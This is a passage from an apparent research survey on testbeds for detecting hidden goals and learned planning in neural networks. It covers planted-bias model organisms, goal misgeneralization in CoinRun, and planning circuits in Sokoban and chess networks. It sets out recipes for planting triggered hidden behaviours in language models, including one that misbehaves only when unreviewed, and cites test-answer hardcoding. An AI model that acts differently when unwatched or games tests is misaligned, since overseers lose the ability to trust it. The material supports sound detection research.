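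Regression networks are still a good test of methods for identifying an algorithm from a network's activations. For the two-layer construction, a probe should find leftover answers of 1 and 2 after the first layer. If an experimenter sets the second leftover to 0 there, the final prediction should fall from 4.5 to 3.3. A detector also has to distinguish gradient descent from other algorithms that give the same answer. Ridge regression, which solves the least-squares problem directly with a penalty on large weights, also predicts 4.5 here if the penalty term added to $\sum_i x_i^2$ is 5/3. If the prompt instead contains two copies of (1, 2), the gradient network predicts 2.16, while ridge regression with the same penalty predicts about 3.27.

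It is harder to test for false alarms. The Alignment Forum essay criticizes another paper for rewriting attention as a gradient update and treating the result as evidence that language models learn by gradient descent. A detector that relied on the same rewriting would find an optimizer in every linear attention layer, whatever the layer had learned.

The regression networks cannot be used to test inverse reinforcement learning, because they take no actions from which to infer a reward. They also cannot be used to test methods that look for imagined future states, a world model or a preferred outcome. Such a method could correctly find none of these in a regression network and still work on the Sokoban and maze networks that learned to plan.

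## Training a network towards a hidden goal

An experimenter can also train a network in the ordinary way, on data that favour a hidden goal over the stated one. The result looks more like a real network than a compiled planner does, and unlike a regression network, it can have an aim that conflicts with its stated purpose. However, as with any trained network, the experimenter is less certain about what it has learned.

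Suppose the network is a medical assistant whose stated goal is to pick the best answer to a clinical question. The hidden goal is to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis whenever the patient is a woman. The procedure would be:

1. Choose a hidden goal that leads to the same behaviour as the stated one on ordinary inputs. Here, male patients get normal answers.
2. Make training data. Include cases where the goals conflict and the hidden one wins, and matched cases where the network should behave normally.
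3. Train the network, and train a control on similar data without the hidden goal.
4. Test both on new inputs where the goals conflict.
5. Look for the hidden behaviour on inputs where it shouldn't appear.
6. Check that the network has kept its other abilities.

The best-known early experiments left the conflicting cases out of the training data, so nobody planted the goals that their agents learned.

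### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

Goal misgeneralization means that an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one of them, an agent played CoinRun, a simple video game. It started at the left of each level, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and was rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

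An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the test needs a base rate. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it had a partial interest in coins.

The training levels were consistent with at least three goals: reach the coin, move right, and reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues had to infer which one the agent had learned. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates values during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. A detector based on the critic might therefore return "reach the wall", while one based on behaviour would return "move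 right". Neither answer could be checked against a known goal because no objective had been planted.

Small changes to the training levels can also change the goal an agent learns. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. To plant "move right", an experimenter could instead reward the agent for reaching the right-hand end in levels where the coin is elsewhere. That would rule out coin-seeking. Including some levels with permeable walls would help rule out wall-seeking.

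Guessing which goal a network will prefer is risky. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that shape tended to matter more than colour in its 108 maze agents. It also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal object, so an experimenter who retrains an existing agent may get a mixture of two goals. The preferences were fairly coherent, in that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

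### Training recipes for language models

Researchers usually plant hidden aims in existing language models through further training, called fine-tuning. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

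- **Demonstrations:** the model imitates conversations in which an assistant shows the quirk, for instance by suggesting an Italian dish for dinner.
- **Synthetic documents:** the model trains on generated texts, such as news articles and advertisements, that contain the quirk indirectly.
- **Preference training:** the model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the one with the quirk.
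- **Integrated preference training:** the researchers alter part of the data from the model's original preference training and run that stage again, so the quirk isn't a late addition.
- **Distillation:** a fresh model imitates the answers of one that already has the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues built the two from different base models, because a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up traits from data that show no sign of them.

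The usual method of preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move. Only the difference in brackets matters. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 15, the loss improves, although the chosen answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. *How to train your model organism* ran into this problem. Without an extra term that rewards the chosen answer's own probability, the average rate of the target behaviour was 17% instead of about 63% for one planted bias. Under aggressive settings,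 models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words.

Control models need training data that matches the data given to the misbehaving models. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models that misbehave only when their instructions indicate that nobody will review the answers. The instructions with and without review differed only in that clause. Each control was trained on the same user prompts, always paired with a good answer. However, the misbehaving models had about twice as many training examples as their controls, and a detector might respond to the extra training.

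In another design, the experimenter trains a model on a known set of candidate policies and then uses reinforcement learning to select one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt has label A and refuses when it has label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. After this training, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on label A only. The model then answered as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to 0%, although the questions were identical.

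They explain this with an idealized model, a mixture of fixed policies $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$. If the weights are a softmax of adjustable scores $\eta_i$, gradient ascent on the average reward $\bar r$ changes the scores at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ in training. Policies with above-average rewards gain at first, and the weight of every policy that falls short of the best eventually goes to zero. Unlike in CoinRun, the experimenter knows beforehand what the network might do outside training. But Alice is a rule for answering and refusing, so a detector that looked for a goal behind it might find none.

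### Checking that the behaviour took hold

*How to train your model organism* proposes three criteria for a model organism: it must reliably show the target behaviour, stay about as capable as its base model and, as mentioned earlier, have natural-looking text and activations. Checking the behaviour requires measuring how often it appears both on prompts with the trigger and on matched prompts without it. The second measurement is needed because a model that diagnosed arthritis in everyone would do well on the first.

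The paper applies these criteria to versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted medical biases. One bias favours arthritis diagnoses for women, another favours aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third favours low doses for Asian patients. In the training cases with a trigger, the biased answer was medically correct half the time. If it had always been correct, the model could have learned to answer well without using the trigger. If it had always been wrong, the model would have lost too much medical accuracy. For the arthritis bias, a model passed if it gave the biased answer in at least 75% of trigger cases and at most 5% of matched cases. For the other two biases, the limits were loosened to at least 60% and at most 30%, because the base model already chose those answers about a quarter of the time. Of 603 candidates, 163 passed.

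Published model organisms can fail such a test too. Kane and colleagues screened 13 models from AuditBench, a public suite of language models with planted hidden behaviours, before using them to test a detection method. They preregistered two conditions:

- The model must show its behaviour on more than 50% of trigger prompts.
- Its rate must exceed that of the control, the original Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 20 percentage points.

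A model that showed its behaviour on 60% of trigger prompts would fail if the original model showed it on 45%. Seven of the 13 models met both conditions. Their behaviours were scepticism about AI regulation, concern for animal welfare, undue optimism towards Anthropic researchers, inventing citations, encouraging emotional attachment, defending the dignity of objects, and hardcoding answers to programming tests. The six that failed included one meant to flatter users, one meant to promote itself, and one meant to secretly favour Russian interests.

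Training may have planted a behaviour even in a model that fails. The original model may already flatter users, or the bias may be too subtle for the judge to notice. But if a detector finds nothing in one of these six models, the experimenter can't tell whether the detector missed a hidden behaviour or there was none to find.

A planted aim can also conflict with what a model has already learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained separate models to serve a user, a grader or OpenAI's leadership. When asked about its aims, the user-serving model named the grader on 5% of questions and the leadership on 7%. The other two models' off-target rates were at most 1% and 2%. Earlier versions of the user-serving model sometimes reasoned that system instructions outrank users, an idea absent from the training data for this aim.

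### Leakage and damage

Szablewski and colleagues' trained models rarely leaked their quirks. On prompts unrelated to the trigger, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of answers on average and 1% at most. Models that were only told to show a quirk, without training, leaked it in up to 12.5% of answers. The researchers also adjusted the training so that most versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates on trigger prompts, because a stronger quirk may be easier to detect regardless of how it was trained.

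Synthetic documents can leak in a different way. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined 18,584 completions from AuditBench models that had trained on documents about a fictional AI system. It found that 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional maker, sometimes in answer to prompts unrelated to AI. Most of the model organisms it tested also had less coherent preferences than their base models. The paper also reported that one AuditBench model often failed to use its reasoning format properly, but a developer of the suite replied that they had deliberately trained without reasoning. Another commenter thought the evidence of general damage was weak, except perhaps for the loss of coherence. A model trained to be poetic, for instance, should not be expected to follow precise instructions as well as before.

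*How to train your model organism* compares how much five training recipes damage a model. Each score below is an average of five measures: general knowledge, chat quality, medical accuracy, how natural the model's reasoning looks, and how natural its activations look. A score of 1 means the model is indistinguishable from the base model. The averages cover only candidates that passed the behaviour test.

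| Recipe | Passed behaviour test | Age bias | Race bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 24 of 72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Demonstrations + chat data | 13 of 72 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 34 of 72 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DPO + chat data | 34 of 72 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DPO, merged with base | 58 of 315 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

DPO did better than demonstrations mainly because it preserved more medical accuracy. Mixing in ordinary chat data, which some researchers recommend to make activations look more natural, made the reasoning easier to tell from the base model's, and the activations already looked natural without it. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of reasoning traces used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

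The last recipe averages the weights of the trained model and the base model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

For one model with the age bias, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 recovered some of the lost abilities without weakening the bias, but at 0.6 the bias fell below the threshold. The pass rate in the table is low partly because some merges weakened the bias too much. The gain over plain DPO was at most 0.012, so merging seems worthwhile mostly because it takes little compute. According to the paper, these measures are only proxies for realism, and an experimenter could over-optimize them.

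### The missing planner

These checks mostly measure behaviour, and none tests whether the model performs search. A model that recommends Italian food might compare several dinners and pick the most Italian one, or it might just associate food with Italian dishes more strongly than before. Either way, it could pass every check. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization, and the language-model recipes don't specify a planner either.

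Training a network towards a hidden goal may not plant one. A model that shows the trained behaviour in 60% of its answers may take one side consistently on six questions out of ten, or it may waver on all of them. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers cannot distinguish a coherent model from an incoherent one. On its own test, which samples repeated answers, frontier models scored high for coherence, while narrowly fine-tuned model organisms were very incoherent.

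Even good behavioural evidence of a goal is not evidence of search. Langosco and colleagues' formal test counts a policy as goal-directed if its path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that headed for the wrong square, and only 6.7% to one that had memorized a single route and got stuck elsewhere. But a lookup-table control would get the same score as the planner it copies.

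These models can therefore test whether a detector recovers a hidden aim, but not whether it detects search. The planner entry in the record stays blank, so the experimenter should not score a detector's output on it. Comparing the model with its control doesn't help, because both started from the same base model and probably still share any search that model runs.

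## Sokoban and maze networks that learned to plan

Some networks seem to learn a planner in ordinary training, although nobody planted one. The best-studied example plays Sokoban. Researchers have read its plans, changed them, and worked out from its weights how it builds them. They therefore understand part of its planner, but they are much less certain about its objective.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

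In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the research uses levels of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, with four boxes and four targets.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without a world model or a search procedure in its architecture. Their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is recurrent and carries a memory, laid out like the board, from one move to the next. In DRC(3,3), three layers each store 32 numbers for every square, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move. Each of these numbers, taken across the whole board, is called a channel, so the network has 96 channels, 32 per layer.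 When a layer updates a square, it mainly uses the values at that square and its eight neighbours, so most information spreads one square at a time.

After a billion steps of reinforcement learning, this network solved 99% of ordinary test levels. A value iteration network, which has a built-in planner, solved only 56%, but that planner is better suited to navigating a map than to pushing boxes.

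Many of the later findings come from a copy that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and released in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Its base objective gives 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps without pushing a box off a target therefore gives 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Guez and colleagues subtracted only 0.01 per step, so experimenters should record the reward for the exact copy they test.

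### Extra thinking steps

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One test was whether the agent played better with more time to compute. They held it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so its memory kept updating while the board stayed the same. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve. In the 2024 copy, six of these steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%, but more than 16 lowered it slightly.

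Extra thinking time seems to help the agent by preventing hasty moves. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them. Without the extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the level.

The agent also makes thinking time for itself. It often walks in a loop before touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the loops in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers retrained the network and let it stand still for a smaller penalty, it did so in place of many of its loops. The loops are therefore probably not just mistakes.

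None of this proves that the network searches. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Pacing outside the box RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban* asked whether the extra time might just let it extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without a memory would. Researchers need to look at the activations to answer that.

### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and used probes to look for two kinds of information about each square:

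- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, so it had just 160 weights. It still predicted both far better than a probe that used the raw board. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers gave the agent five thinking steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

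They then edited the plans. To make the agent represent a class $k$, such as "a box will go right from here", at square $(x, y)$, they added the probe's vector for that class to the activations there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers designed levels with a short and a long route. They then edited the agent's activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and add the direction that started the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits succeeded 90% to 99% of the time when the agent had to walk the long route, and 56% to 81% of the time when it had to push a box along it. Random vectors of similar size succeeded 28% to 34% of the time in the walking tests and 4% to 32% in the box-pushing tests, so a 30% success rate would mean very little in some of these tests.

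There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is mostly examples in which it plans a direct route, then switches to a longer one when the direct route turns out to be blocked.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on hard levels in 2024. They used a more careful edit, which raises a probe's score $p \cdot h$ to a threshold $\alpha$ and changes the activations $h$ no more than necessary:

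$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

If the score is 4 and the threshold is 30, the edit adds 26 to the score. If the score is already 35, nothing changes.

The probe for the agent's own moves had an F1 score of 72.3 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 100 is perfect), but edits based on it changed the agent's behaviour as intended only 7.1% of the time. The probe for box moves had an F1 score of 86.4, and its edits worked 49.3% of the time. That rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, because the network tends to resist pushes that would obviously trap a box. A detector scored only on prediction could score well on the agent's moves without having found much that drives behaviour on these levels.

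### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that they did not need probes, because individual channels, which they call path channels, already hold the plan. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Box moves | 20 |
| Agent moves | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
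| Next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three types make up the 59 path channels. Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two squares right to reach its target, with nothing in the way. The network builds the plan roughly as follows.

1. **Start.** Filters that respond to boxes and targets switch on path channels beside them.
2. **Extend.** The network's weights copy this activity one square further at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker connections between the channels for different directions allow a path to turn, so it tends to go straight until something blocks it.
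3. **Stop.** Negative values at walls and targets keep a path from running into a wall or past its target.
4. **Prune.** If a path hits a dead end, the extension weights carry the negative value back along it. The path fades, and another can take its place.
5. **Choose.** Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest wins. In this example, "down, then right" and "right, then down" are equally good, and a slight difference in strength decides between them.
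6. **Act.** The network copies the box's path into the channels for the agent's own moves, adds a path from the agent to the box, and reads off the next move at the agent's square.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

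Several interventions support this account, including the memory-wiping test mentioned earlier. That test erased only what a channel remembered from earlier steps, and let the network recompute the channel's value from the current board. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because wiping a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

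Another test edited the activations to make the agent take a different action than it was about to take. As with the earlier 82.5% figure, an edit counted as a success if any of the alternatives worked.

| Activations changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels only | 86.3% |
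| Agent channels only | 53.2% |

The two highest rates are weak evidence of planning, because those channels come just before the output and a network without a plan would need similar ones. The 88.1% rate is more informative. The agent channels do worse on their own because they only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box.

To test pruning, the researchers found cases in which part of a plan suddenly faded after a neighbouring square turned negative. They then changed the negative value to a positive one. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. To test the choice between directions, they built a level with two equally good routes. When they cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

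The account also predicts that the network will fail when a box is too far from its target, because activity weakens as a path gets longer. The network does fail on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. After the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. They also found path channels and extension weights in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points.

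### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The 2024 paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. It reports strong evidence of a plan but "very limited evidence supporting search". A probe for the value of a plan failed. The benefit of extra thinking time on a level also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore on that level. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly. *Pacing outside the box: RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban* nevertheless called the same network a mesa-optimizer that year.

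The 2025 paper argues that the network is a mesa-optimizer and supplies some of the missing evidence. It shows two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects one of them. This mechanism compares the strengths of moves at each square but does not add up the value of a whole plan, so whether it counts as search depends on how strictly one reads the definition. It seems close enough to search for the network to serve as a positive case for detectors that look for planning.

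The case for an explicit objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels act somewhat like a value function, since targets raise their values and obstacles lower them. But these values leave out the penalty of 0.1 per step. In one hand-built level, the researchers started the network's memory with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, even though it needs at least six more pushes and so would earn at least 0.6 less under the training reward. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. It normally takes short routes because they tend to connect the box to the target first.

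There are at least two ways to record this. The objective could be "put boxes on targets", with a planner that favours whichever route connects first, or "put boxes on targets quickly", with a planner that makes mistakes when someone tampers with its memory. Ordinary play mostly fits both, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The experiment supports the first, but it used a single level. The step penalty may also affect the output that estimates future reward. The researchers think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels, although they did not establish this.

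Twenty-one channels remain unlabelled, and the researchers can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

### Maze networks

Researchers have also looked for planning in networks that solve mazes. The post *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* proposed training small transformers on mazes to find out whether they search. It warned that sophisticated search might be hard to distinguish from crude heuristics that are good enough for mazes.

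Some of the same researchers later studied such models in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards et al., 2024). They trained two transformers to write out the path through a maze from a list of the connections between squares. One model had a single internal feature for each connection, and switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the model go through the wall. In the other model, switching on the connection-specific feature worked 35% of the time. In both, adding connections worked better than removing them. This is good evidence for a world model, but it doesn't show how either model picks a path. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route, and the models didn't need to compare route lengths.

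*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports that another maze network repeatedly fills in dead ends until only the path between the two endpoints is left. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that the range of goals it can pursue is very limited. The network would be a useful borderline case for a detector because it finds the right path without comparing routes.

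The clearest evidence about a goal comes from an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used three measures of distance to predict which it would reach, with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it follows.

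"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" reports that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer track the cheese's location. Replacing the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

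However, moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. A detector that found a twelfth channel could well be right. The experiments also don't show that the agent compares routes, so the agent's planner entry should stay blank.

### Scoring a detector on a partly known network

With a planted network, the experimenter can mark any answer that the record covers. With these networks, it is safer to mark only the claims that interventions support, and to leave the rest unscored. For the Sokoban network, that might look like this:

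| Claim | Support from interventions | Use in scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels hold a plan for the boxes | Memory erasure and edits on many levels | Score it |
| Negative values prune long-term plans | 85.1% success | Score it |
| Directions compete at a square | A specially built level | Score it on similar levels |
| Path values ignore the step penalty | One level with altered memory | Report it separately |
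| The network has an explicit objective | Indirect | Leave it unscored |
| Function of the unlabelled channels | None for individual channels | Leave it unscored |

If a detector reports something that isn't in the record, the experimenter should turn the report into a prediction, such as "changing this channel will make the agent push the box left", and test it rather than count it as a false alarm. The experimenter should compare the result with the results of random edits of the same size and with the researchers' own success rate, such as the 88.1% for the box and agent channels.

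Because each record holds for only one set of weights, the experimenter shouldn't apply Taufeeque and colleagues' channel labels to the network that Bush and colleagues studied. General features probably carry over better. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) decoded gradually improving plans from other recurrent Sokoban networks. A four-layer network had more of its plan ready at first, but a two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and solved almost as many levels. A detector applied only at the first move could therefore underestimate the shallower network's planning.

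Negative controls are harder to find, because both Bush and colleagues and the 2024 paper found evidence of plans even in an ordinary feed-forward network trained on Sokoban. An early copy of the DRC is probably a better choice than such a network. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the weights that make directions compete were absent for the first 10 million of 2 billion training steps and in place by 19 million. A copy from those first 10 million steps has the same architecture but lacks this part of the planner. It also plays much worse, so the detector's input shouldn't include how well each copy plays.

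In a talk, Taufeeque and colleagues suggested their network as a possible test case for automated interpretability. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, ran a test of this kind based on Bush and colleagues' paper. They gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the research question, but withheld the paper and turned off web access. The teams recovered an average of 75.8% of the paper's findings, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts beforehand. The teams did better at finding what probes could read than at explaining how the plans form or changing them, and they missed that the network plans from both ends.

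The models may have seen the paper in training, but the same models recovered at most 19.2% in other research systems, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the score measures agreement with one paper, and some of that paper's findings, including planning from both ends, were based on examples rather than interventions. Anyone who reuses this test should report the findings supported by interventions separately from the others.

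## Chess networks that play without external search as negative controls

The best Sokoban control so far, an early copy of the DRC, plays much worse than the finished network. If a detector flags the finished network but not the early copy, it may have detected planning or something else that comes with skill, such as the ability to recognize stuck boxes. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a network that plays well without searching.

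Chess seems a good place to look for a negative control. Conventional engines such as Stockfish search through huge numbers of future positions, but some neural networks now play very well without an external search program.

### Grandmaster-level play without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish rates a move. Their dataset, ChessBench, comes from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion examples. To play, a short program runs the network once for every legal move $a$ in position $s$ and picks the one with the highest predicted value:

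$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat{Q}(s,a).$$

The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network is not just a table of stored positions.

Two parts of the program complicate the claim that it plays without search. When both the network and Stockfish rated the network's top five moves above 99%, the program played Stockfish's choice, because otherwise it sometimes played aimlessly in won positions. An experimenter should remove this step. The loop over legal moves is a bigger problem. It lists the options, scores each by an explicit criterion and picks the best, so the network and the loop together come close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. *Mastering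 Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this way of playing as emulating a search of depth 1.

A policy network scores all the moves in one pass, so it doesn't need to loop over them. Monroe and Chalmers trained one with 243 million parameters that was rated slightly higher than Ruoss and colleagues' largest network (2347 against 2299) and solved the same share of puzzles, using about one-thirtieth of the computation per move.

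Neither design determines whether the network searches internally. Both networks learned from the results of search, and one way to predict those results is to learn some search. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, and 32 layers brought no further gain. They suggest that deeper transformers may be able to spread the repeated steps of a search across their layers, but heuristics that build on one another would also benefit from depth.

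### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the policy network alone. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and each square is one token. A slightly smaller version has a Lichess rating above 2600 without search.

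The study used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a tiny network with 390,000 parameters does not. In each puzzle, the player makes the 1st and 3rd moves and the opponent makes the 2nd. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the 3rd move while it is still choosing the 1st. The study found three kinds of evidence that it does.

- **Overwriting a square.** The researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board where the best move no longer worked. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the 3rd move lands lowered the log odds of the correct 1st move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the 1st move's destination, the most influential other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.
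- **Cutting a connection.** One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the 3rd move's destination to the 1st move's. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.
- **Reading the move.** A probe predicted the 3rd move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

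The comparison with the random copy shows that the probe's accuracy doesn't come entirely from the probe itself. It doesn't show how well the same probe would do on a strong player that relies on heuristics, which might also mark the square of the next attack, and that control is missing. The interventions are stronger evidence because they show that the network's choice of move depends on information at the future square and on a specific pathway from it.

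However, Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several, which they would call search. They also chose unusually difficult positions, so the network may rely on heuristics in most others. They suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network may also look ahead, since its architecture and strength are similar.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

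*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests on the same network to the 5th and 7th moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Probes were less accurate for later moves. For the 7th, accuracy was low but still above that of a random network.

The effects depended heavily on which squares the moves landed on. They were strongest when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture the piece there. The attention head in layer 12 mattered most in these cases, especially when the line ended in checkmate. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. A general search procedure would not obviously need to treat these cases differently, so this looks more like a set of learned tactics than a textbook search. But the same patterns appeared both early and late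 in a line, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism instead of memorizing each case.

Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles where it gave two first moves about equal probability. Overwriting the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. This is the most direct evidence that the network compares alternative lines, but Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

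### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

A chess network that misses simple tactics may not be a safe negative control, because its earlier layers may still favor the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the final output stage of Leela's policy network to the activations of earlier layers, to see what move the network would have made if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first, but the final layer ranked a different move first.

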